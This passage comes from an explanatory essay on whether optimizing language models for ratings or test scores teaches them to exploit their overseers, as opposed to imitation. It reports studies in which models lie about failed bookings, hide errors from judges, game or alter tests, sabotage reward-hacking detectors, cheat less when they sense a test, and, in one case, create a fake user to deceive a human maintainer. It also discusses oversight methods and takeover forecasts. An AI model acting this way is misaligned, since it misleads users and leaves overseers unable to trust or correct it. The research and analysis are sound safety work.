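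The judges worked under time limits, and with an hour per program they might have caught many of these errors. The study didn't test how the effect changes with more time or more expert judges.

### Approval from users

Companies can also train a chatbot on its users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on the ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

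In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings when the model encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to do so.

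Most users probably don't reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in the second setting vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognize these users from how they described themselves, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't change.

As we saw earlier, an overseer who errs at random 1% of the time barely changes an answer's average score. But if 2% of users are vulnerable and reliably rate a harmful answer higher, the model can learn to give that answer only to them, and the sensible ratings of the other 98% won't prevent it. Paid labelers are harder to target because a prompt normally contains no information about who will grade the answer. A policy trained on their ratings can exploit only mistakes that many labelers share.

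The starting model had already gone through safety training, so it wasn't a pure imitator. But it behaved well in nearly all of these settings before it was optimized for ratings, so the change is good evidence that the optimization caused the harm. Preliminary experiments with a form of expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate its own highest-rated answers, gave similar results. Imitation therefore doesn't prevent the harm if the answers to imitate are chosen using faulty ratings.

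The study's weak point is that language models stood in for users, rating answers according to instructions about what those users would like. The results show what training can do when users are vulnerable, but not how many people would rate answers this way.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

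Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in a reward built from the same kind of data. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

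The episode fits Williams and colleagues' findings, but it is much weaker evidence about cause. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after. Both versions had also been trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, so the comparison is between two mixtures of rewards rather than between imitation and reward optimization.

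### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lying about the booking worked because the users couldn't see the error. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze such cases mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let s be everything that happened in a run and G(s) its true value. The judge sees only part of s and forms a belief about the rest, so her comparisons reflect the value she expects given what she saw, G_obs(s). If what she sees depends only on what happened, RLHF with unlimited comparisons finds the policy with the highest average G_obs, even if another policy has a higher average G.

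In any run, the judge either overestimates the value, underestimates it or gets it right. Averaging over all of a policy's runs gives

average G_obs − average G = average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose the policy that looks best to the judge is not actually the best, and the best policy does not look best. The policy that looks best then has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the best policy, so the left side is larger for it, and the right side must be too. This means the judge either overestimates it by more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it by less, which they call overjustification, or both.

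Suppose an agent's attempts to install some software succeed half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a failure with visible error messages −4, and a failure with hidden ones −5. An agent that leaves errors visible averages 1 point, and the judge scores it correctly. If the agent hides them, a failure leaves an empty log, which could also mean that the agent never tried, an outcome worth 0. A judge who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure scores the empty log at −1. The agent that hides errors then averages 2.5 points from the judge, although its true average is 0.5. Training will favor hiding errors unless the judge is at least 80% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

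A judge can also be too suspicious. If she assumes that a sparse log means the agent skipped the work, the agent gets higher ratings by producing long reports that she'd rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

They ran small simulations of both problems. The agents changed strategy almost exactly where the theory predicted.

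The theorem also covers DPO, since DPO's implied reward comes from the same comparisons. The theorem doesn't compare either method with imitation. An imitator would hide errors if the people it copied hid theirs, but the judge's limited view would give it no incentive to start hiding them.

### Programs as judges

For coding agents, the judge is often a program that runs tests on the finished work. An agent may be able to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, or change the tests themselves, both of which researchers call reward hacking.

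*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because their graders were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

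When the researchers in the study told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. High reward for cheating was therefore not enough to cause the wider misbehavior. The researchers had supplied information about the exploits, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided.

Imitation can spread bad behavior in a similar way. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on examples of insecure code or low-stakes reward hacking sometimes misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Someone had to provide the bad examples in those experiments, but with reinforcement learning, a model can learn bad behavior from a faulty grader without any demonstrations.

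Thaman tested 13 models on long tasks that required tools, such as searching a service log for certain records. Each task had an honest solution and some shortcuts, such as a file that contained the answers. The instructions didn't mention grading or cheating.

The test included two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitation, took a forbidden shortcut 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, took one 13.9% of the time. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks.

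Thaman calls this an observational comparison, and it is less controlled than the one in Wen and colleagues' study. R1-Zero did not start from V3's finished policy, and it had no imitation stage, so the lack of demonstrations of good behavior could explain part of the gap. V3's training also included some reinforcement learning. Among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning also cheated more than others from the same company. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were also trained with reinforcement learning, never cheated on the standard tasks.

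Cheating rose for all 13 models when Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. The rate went from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Sonnet's increase alone could be chance, but an increase in every model is unlikely to be. Where models' reasoning was visible, 72% of the cheating came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient.

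### Have newer models stopped cheating?

Cheating rates have fallen in several recent models, although the figures depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview included coding problems that could be passed only by cheating. According to the notes on that report in *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat lowered Mythos Preview's rate to 20.0% and Opus 4.6's to 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, the same instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated on 31.6% with the instruction and 24.0% without it. MIRI's September 2026 survey, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, also reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

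In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan published much lower cheating rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% (何, 2026, *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*).

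Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. If that makes 125 runs per model, a rate of 0.8% is one run, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. Chance could therefore explain GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over the Claude models, but not Gemini's much higher rate. The test also counts behavior other than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

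The same two Claude models did worse on a different benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a November 2026 post, peralice of Goodhart Labs found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

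A lower score on such a test can therefore mean that a model cheats less in general, or that it cheats less only when it recognizes a test. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weakness in a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The experiments took a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

None of these tests of new models includes a model trained only by imitation for comparison. The new models were trained with long mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning, while their developers also repaired graders and trained against cheating. The results can show that a model cheats and roughly how often, but not how much of the cheating reward optimization caused or which change reduced it.

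### Christiano's warning

The fall in measured cheating has not reassured Christiano, who helped invent RLHF. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them.

*Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) paraphrases Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, as saying that training rewards models for high scores and doesn't teach them to help people. On this view, RLHF is only a temporary fix. Christiano gave an example from a UK AI Security Institute test, in which a Claude agent submitted malicious code to a project. When the project's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable.

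In the incident, an agent deceived a person who was checking its work. There was no comparison model, so we can't tell whether reward optimization caused the deception, and we can't infer much from a single case about how often this happens. The evidence that optimization can teach a model to mislead its judges comes from controlled studies, such as the one by Wen and colleagues, which used much weaker models. Christiano's forecast extends that finding to systems far more capable than any in those experiments.

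According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will work for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The lower cheating rates of late 2026 are consistent with that forecast, and also with a more hopeful one in which these fixes keep working.

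## Does staying close to the imitator prevent exploitation?

Several methods fall between pure imitation, which ignores scores, and unlimited optimization, which relies on them completely. These methods start with a policy that copies the overseer (the imitator) and use scores to change it by a limited amount. The hope is that answers the imitator would plausibly give are unlikely to fool the judge badly.

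### Copying only the answers that score well

In filtered imitation, trainers collect answers from people or from the imitator, score them, discard the low-scoring ones, and train the policy to copy the rest. The training uses the ordinary imitation loss, but the filter acts as a reward by giving kept answers a weight of 1 and discarded ones a weight of 0. If the current policy wrote the answers, the update is therefore the policy gradient for a pass-fail reward.

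If a share p of the imitator's answers pass, a policy that perfectly imitates only the passing answers produces each of them 1/p times as often as the imitator does. Its KL divergence from the imitator is therefore log(1/p) nats.

Expert iteration repeats the cycle, with each new policy writing the next batch of answers. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are right, and the filter passes all the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. After one round, the share of wrong answers drops from 70% to 19%. If the filter's errors are independent from round to round, a second round cuts the share to about 2%. If the filter passes the same wrong answers every time, everything the policy now writes passes, and further rounds leave the share at 19%.

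A filter that keeps the best-scoring part of each batch discards some answers every round, however well they score. Keeping the better half ten times has the same effect as keeping the top 1 in 1,024 of the original answers. Each step is imitation, but the pressure toward high scores accumulates, which may be why expert iteration produced much the same manipulation as other training in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Using fewer rounds limits this pressure but also limits improvement, because the policy can only learn from good answers it already gives.

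### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which selects actions by a rule that comes with a guarantee. It ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). If q is 1%, it picks from the highest-scoring actions that together make up 1% of the imitator's choices.

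The guarantee takes two steps. The quantilizer either rules an answer out or makes it 1/q times as likely, so no answer's probability can grow by more than that factor. Now let c(y) be the harm that answer y does, which is zero or more. Then

average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the imitator

The proof assumes nothing else about c, so the bound covers harms that nobody anticipated. If q is 1% and the imitator gives a disastrous answer once in a million answers, the quantilizer gives one at most once in 10,000 answers.

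Best-of-100 has the same guarantee. In terms of an answer's rank u, its density is 100u⁹⁹, which never exceeds 100. The two methods differ in what they gain:

| | 1% quantilizer | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible growth in an answer's probability | 100 times | 100 times |
| Chance of an answer from the imitator's top 1% | 100% | 63% |
| Average score in standard deviations, if scores are normal | 2.67 | 2.51 |
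| KL divergence from the imitator, nats | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Taylor proved that no policy with the same cap on harm gets a higher expected score than the quantilizer. But a higher score isn't always better. If 1% of answers get undeserved top marks, the quantilizer returns one of them every time, while best-of-100 sometimes misses them.

The quantilizer can also use more computation without adding risk. If it draws 10,000 answers and picks one at random from the best 100, the cap is still 100. Picking the single best answer instead would raise the cap to 10,000.

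A smaller q raises the score but loosens the cap on harm. *When to use quantilization* treats an action's true value as its score plus a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part is always a loss, and it averages k for the imitator, the quantilizer's true value is at least its average score minus k/q. With normally distributed scores and k = 0.01, this gives:

| q | Average score | Most hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
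|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 2.5% | 2.34 | 0.4 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The best setting is near 2.5% here, but finding it requires knowing k, which the overseer's scores can't reveal.

The guarantee also depends on what the scores don't measure. If ordinary human actions have large hidden benefits and large hidden harms that cancel out on average, a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation has a guarantee. But if hidden losses can never be large, maximizing the score may be better.

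Repeated decisions weaken the cap. A policy that chooses from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps can make some sequences of choices 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the imitator. Quantilizing over whole sequences keeps the original cap but gains much less per step.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF usually limits the policy with a KL penalty. We have already used the formula for the ideal policy under this penalty, and it takes only a little algebra to derive. Training maximizes the average score minus β × D(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the imitator. Putting both terms inside one average gives

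objective = −β × average under π of log [ π(y | x) / ( π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

Let Z(x) be the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by it turns the denominator into a probability distribution, π*, and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β D(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. The optimum is therefore the imitator's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

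Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The imitator is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer, even with a perfect reward, and the model would lose its variety and any useful measure of its own uncertainty. Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF works because it moves the model toward a sensible target distribution, and that calling it reward maximization misses this.

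The Bayesian reading also shows how heavily the policy relies on the reward model when β is small. Under Bradley–Terry, a one-point lead in reward means the odds are 2.7 to 1 that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer. When β is 1, that lead multiplies the policy's odds of giving that answer over the other by 2.7. When β is 0.05, it multiplies them by 2.7 twenty times over, as if 20 independent labelers had each supplied the same evidence. If the lead comes from a fixed error, the update counts that error 20 times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on settings like β.

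*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gain in score at the optimum is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences from π* to π₀ and from π₀ to π*. It also proves that the true reward falls further short of the ideal as reward errors grow and the penalty weakens. In its experiments, best-of-n came close to the best possible tradeoff between score and KL.

A KL limit restricts the average log probability ratio between the policy and the imitator, which leaves room for large increases in rare behavior. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy could raise the probability of an answer from one in a billion to about one half. A quantilizer with the same maximum divergence has a q of 1 in 22,026, so it could raise that probability to at most 1 in 45,000. Heavy-tailed reward errors weaken a KL penalty further, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty worked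 no better than early stopping.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

These methods all measure a policy's distance from a model of the overseer. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to such a model may not keep the policy close to the overseer.

An imitator can score very well in training and still give an answer the person never would, such as an insult, one time in 1,000. A policy identical to that imitator has zero divergence from it, but D(policy ‖ person) is infinite. A policy that gives the insult every time has a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator.

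More data might seem to fix this. Cohen and colleagues prove that it helps remarkably little, even for an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behavior. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The imitator favors shorter programs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.
2. For every program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then does whatever earns the most reward.
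3. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight. Past data can't lower this share, because both programs made the same predictions.
4. Once the event happens, a policy can follow the second program for the rest of its life at a total cost of at most Δ bits of KL divergence, or 0.69Δ nats.

The penalty is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. As data accumulate, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

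They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. The trained policy played a teacher, and the original Mixtral served as both the student and the imitator. The teacher earned a reward for each student reply based on how positive it sounded. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune, so they built the policy so that it could not exceed a total KL budget for each conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, and these were scored as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. Empty replies let the teacher fit many turns into a conversation of 256 tokens, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because after several empty turns Mixtral also predicts more of them. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently.

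A 10-nat budget is enough to turn a behavior that occurs in one of every 22,000 conversations into one that occurs in all of them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly does not respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teacher above the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

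The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best way to earn this reward, so the result doesn't show that reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody could build. But the experiment shows that a policy can use a modest budget to lock in behavior that the people who produced the training data would almost never exhibit.

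The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person for help. As long as the set includes an accurate model of the person, any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the person.

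This policy sometimes asks instead of acting, but does so less often over time. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues also expect the limit to rule out the best superhuman performance, because it blocks behavior that no person would show. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that this could rule out a lot of good behavior. We might want an AI to cure malaria even if some of the steps were ones no person would take.

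### Stronger penalties and pessimistic selection

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. If w is the probability of an answer under the policy divided by its probability under the imitator, then KL is the average of log w over the policy's answers, and χ² is half the average of w over those answers, minus a constant. If the policy makes its answers 1,000 times as likely as the imitator does, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the χ² divergence is about 500.

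There is a good reason to average w. Suppose e is the reward model's error on an answer. Then

average |e| under π = average of w|e| under π₀ ≤ √( C × average of e² under π₀ )

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where C is the average of w over the policy's answers. A χ² limit therefore lets us turn the reward model's accuracy on the imitator's answers into a guarantee about the optimized policy. If the root-mean-square error on the imitator's answers is 0.1 and C is 4, the policy's average error is at most 0.2. When C is 100, as for a 1% quantilizer, the limit is 1.

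*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a χ² penalty to modify DPO. In the resulting method, χPO, the implied reward depends on w + log w instead of log w alone. If rewards range from 0 to R, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as the imitator does, compared with roughly 1 + R/β times under χ². With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

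One of their examples has four possible answers. Here it is with β = 0.1 and a reward model that overrates a rare answer it has no data about:

| Answer | True reward | Reward model's score | Imitator | KL penalty | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 5% | about 0% | 0.2% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Common and bad | 0 | 0 | 40% | about 0% | 2% |
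| **Average true reward** | | | **0.30** | **0.03** | **0.36** |

The policy with a KL penalty does much worse than the imitator, while χPO does slightly better. A stronger KL penalty would help here, since raising β to 0.5 gives an average true reward of about 0.34. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved that in some problems of this kind, no choice of β lets DPO match χPO's guarantee. When the reward model is right, a χ² penalty sacrifices more reward than a KL penalty because it also limits how far the policy can favor a rare answer that is excellent.

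*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to choosing among sampled answers. For best-of-n, C is at most n, so the upper bound on average error grows with √n. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it also allows a larger average error, so best-of-n depends on choosing the right n. In practice, the right n may be unknown, especially for an individual prompt.

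Their alternative sets a cutoff score from the sample and accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far it scores above the cutoff. The penalty strength β controls how selective this is, so drawing more answers doesn't increase the pressure. They tested it on grade-school math problems, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with giving a single answer:

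| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented a drop in performance with the weakest reward model and lowered performance little or not at all with the strongest. The comparison favors pessimism, though, because Huang, Block and colleagues chose the best β for pessimism in each case but used the same large n for best-of-n throughout. Many of the differences across their tests were too small to be statistically significant.

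Trainers can also build the caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports fine-tuning a reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar answers. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but those trained with the pessimistic model did better without one, apparently because the penalty excluded good policies far from the imitator. How close a policy should stay to the imitator therefore depends on how far the reward model can be trusted.

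### Meeting halfway

Every method so far takes the overseer's behavior as fixed. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, Christiano proposed that she change how she does the task so that the model can copy her. This would turn Wei Dai's suggestion about simplifying her teaching into a game with three players:

1. A human, Hugh, always completes the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like the AI's.
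2. The AI, Arthur, tries to make its work look like Hugh's.
3. A second AI, Eva, tries to tell which is which.

In the block-stacking example, Eva would notice that Hugh stacks quickly and that Arthur either stacks slowly or fails. Hugh can't fail, so he would learn to stack slowly. Arthur could then match him by stacking slowly.

No player in this game gets a reward for results in the world, which removes much of the incentive to find a harmful shortcut. Eva can also treat a catastrophic action as a sign that Arthur chose it, so Arthur has a reason to avoid such actions. After training, people would only need to repeat the game occasionally. Each time, Hugh would see the situation but not Arthur's planned action and choose his own action, and then Eva would compare the two.

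The game can teach only what both players can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur learns nothing, even though both can move. Hugh also has to understand what gives him away to Eva. Christiano suggested in *Imitation and justification*, on Arbital, that people could also explain their choices. Someone teaching an AI to play Go might point out which groups of stones are dead, and the AI would learn to produce both the move and the reason. He still thought imitating a person might be harder than solving the problem itself, and was unsure how much a helpful teacher could do about this.

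### Distillation on the student's own answers

On-policy distillation leaves the teacher unchanged. The *‘imitation learning’ directory* on gwern.net labels it "DAgger for LLMs", because the student trains on its own answers. Training raises

average under the student of [ log T(y | x) − log π(y | x) ]

where T is the teacher. This is reward optimization, with the teacher's log probability as the reward and a bonus for variety. It equals −D(π ‖ T), so its maximum is an exact copy of the teacher. A capable student has nothing to gain by finding an answer that the teacher overrates and giving it more often than the teacher would.

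A weaker student can still go wrong. With the student's distribution first in the divergence, the robot matched its teacher most closely by failing every time. Students may also write text unlike anything the teacher learned from, where the teacher's probabilities are less reliable. If the teacher is an imitator, matching it closely doesn't guarantee a close match to the person it learned from. The method also gives up the student's chance to exceed the teacher, so it works better with an amplified overseer as the teacher than with an ordinary person.

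### How tight should the limit be?

Every method that uses scores needs someone to set the limit. Wei Dai raised this problem after Christiano suggested a KL constraint or meeting halfway to stop reinforcement learning from exploiting an overseer's weaknesses. Dai pointed out that a designer has to choose the constraint in advance and apply it to every situation. An overseer who searches for an answer herself can adapt by deciding how many candidates to consider and by not generating ones that might trigger a flaw in her own judgment.

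The examples above suggest that it is hard to choose one limit for all cases. The best q for a quantilizer depends on harms that the score misses, and the best n for best-of-n varies from prompt to prompt. A limit of 10 nats may be too small to change a long report much, but it was enough to make Mixtral's teacher stop talking.

Christiano thought such constraints were tricky but might help. He was more concerned that searching many actions for the highest-scoring one is a good algorithm, and an AI that can't use it safely won't be competitive. Even imitative amplification includes such searches, because the people it copies search for good answers too. He therefore thought the overseer's weaknesses would need fixing in any case.

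## Can a stronger overseer withstand the optimization?

If limits on the policy aren't enough, the alternative is to improve the overseer until even a heavily optimized policy can find little to exploit. Approval-based amplification is meant to do this by having each new model also help the overseer judge.

### The case for maximizing approval

Christiano's *In defense of maximization* describes a hypothetical AI that proposes a series of actions. The overseer reviews a small fraction of them in advance, and the AI carries out the rest unreviewed. The AI chooses whichever action she would rate highest if she reviewed it. That action might be one she misunderstands, or one that comes with an argument that exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, just looking at the proposal could compromise her computer and give the AI control of the ratings.

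Christiano gave four reasons to be less worried:

1. The overseer approves actions, not outcomes. This rules out many ways of producing a result that only looks good, and leaves mainly misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer.
2. While judging, she can consult AI systems about as capable as the one she is judging. They can raise objections and correct her reasoning, or argue for rival proposals.
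3. Before judging, she can have slightly weaker AI systems look for problems in the review process. This matters most for attacks that would do irreversible damage as soon as she saw them.
4. Her approval might also govern the AI's internal steps, and she would try not to approve a step that searches for ways to trick her. Some routines at the bottom would still just maximize, but they could be weaker than she is.

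He couldn't think of a credible, concrete scenario in which maximizing approval would be especially harmful. Even so, he would have preferred a system that didn't apply its ingenuity to exploiting its users.

The first reason offers little protection against the failures that Wen and colleagues measured. Their readers judged the arguments directly, not by later outcomes, and training still made wrong answers more convincing. But those readers had no AI help, so the experiment doesn't test the second reason, on which Christiano's case relies heavily.

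### Knowing what the model knows

An overseer can be smarter than the model and still know less about a particular answer. *Informed oversight*, a page on Arbital, illustrates this with a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. The model finds one and outputs part of it. The overseer finds a different solution, so she can't tell whether the model's part belongs to a complete one.

Here the model can prove its answer is good by showing the whole solution. A harder example is a request for cat pictures with no hidden messages. If the overseer can't detect the messages, she has to give every picture the same score, so the model has no incentive to leave them out. Pointing out a hidden message would prove that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean.

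Informed oversight is the problem of giving the overseer all the information the model has about how good its answer is. If the score she gives is as accurate as any estimate the model could make, the model can't increase its expected reward by choosing an answer it estimates to be worse.

Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't simply reject any action she didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a model may learn from experience that they work. An overseer who always rejected them would give up useful abilities that other AI systems would have.

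*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes larger penalties for violations that are hard to detect. If a check catches a forbidden action with probability p, the overseer sets the penalty at K/p, where K is larger than any possible gain from the action. The average penalty is then K, however small p is. For example, if p is 1 in 1,000 and K is 10 points, the penalty is 10,000 points.

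False alarms limit how far this can go. If the check wrongly flags a harmless action one time in 10,000, that action loses 1 point on average. If it does so one time in 1,000, harmless actions lose as much as forbidden ones. The method also assumes that each forbidden action has some chance of being detected, so it can compensate for a check that misses at random but not for one that always misses a certain kind of action.

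The overseer could also look inside the model, although she would need to understand how it works. According to a February 2026 abstract on FAR.AI's *All Publications* page, a deception detector can provide a useful training signal against reward hacking, but only with a sufficiently strong KL penalty. The policy therefore still had to be limited, even with better oversight.

### Making the overseer harder to fool

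Christiano hoped that security amplification would address the overseer's remaining weaknesses. *Universality and security amplification* defines this as combining many cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. An attack is a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. Security amplification is aimed at errors that every copy of an agent shares, while voting reduces errors that vary from copy to copy.

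Suppose one input in a million fools the overseer, and each round of security amplification makes such inputs ten times rarer. After three rounds, only one in a billion fools it. The chance of finding one in a search of a million random inputs falls from 63% to 0.1%. Reinforcement learning can do better than random search because it builds on partial successes, so the real improvement could be smaller.

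Christiano proposed dividing the input so that no copy ever saw all of it. If a certain phrase makes every copy fail, a different copy could read each word, and others could work with descriptions of what the words mean together. An attacker would then have to get the group to produce the phrase itself.

A misleading argument is harder to handle this way, because some copy eventually has to decide whether the argument is convincing. The copies could check each step separately, then check whether the steps together justify the conclusion. But an argument might be convincing at every level of checking and still be wrong. Christiano later concluded that this method couldn't work on its own, although he still thought the basic approach was plausible. Even if the method worked, it would remove only weaknesses inherited from people, and training could add new ones.

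### Attacks that no model planned

Christiano's main hope for protecting the reward was that the overseer would be smarter than the model and could follow its reasoning, so she could notice it planning an attack. Dai objected that training can produce an attack without any model planning one. For example, a model working on something unrelated might have a line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment. The answer would get a high reward, so training would make that line of thought more common. Searching the model's reasoning for an intention to deceive wouldn't reveal the problem.

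The small models that learned to begin their sums with "Certainly" show how simple this can be. The reward favored the word, and the models could have learned to use it without understanding why.

Hubinger agreed that the concern was real. His first reply was that such an attack should take many training steps to develop. If the attack takes at least r steps, an amplified version of an earlier model can inspect the models that follow before the attack is complete. If the amplified model finds a problem, the trainers can retrain from a point before the problem began. With a binary search, inspecting a sequence of 1,000 models would take about 10 checks.

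He also argued that the overseer only has to be unsure about an attack, not recognize it, because the trainers can then make the model more transparent. Many attacks would exploit something the model knows and the overseer doesn't, which informed oversight should prevent. Dai answered that ruling out one class of attack doesn't help much, and that a strong argument would have to cover every class.

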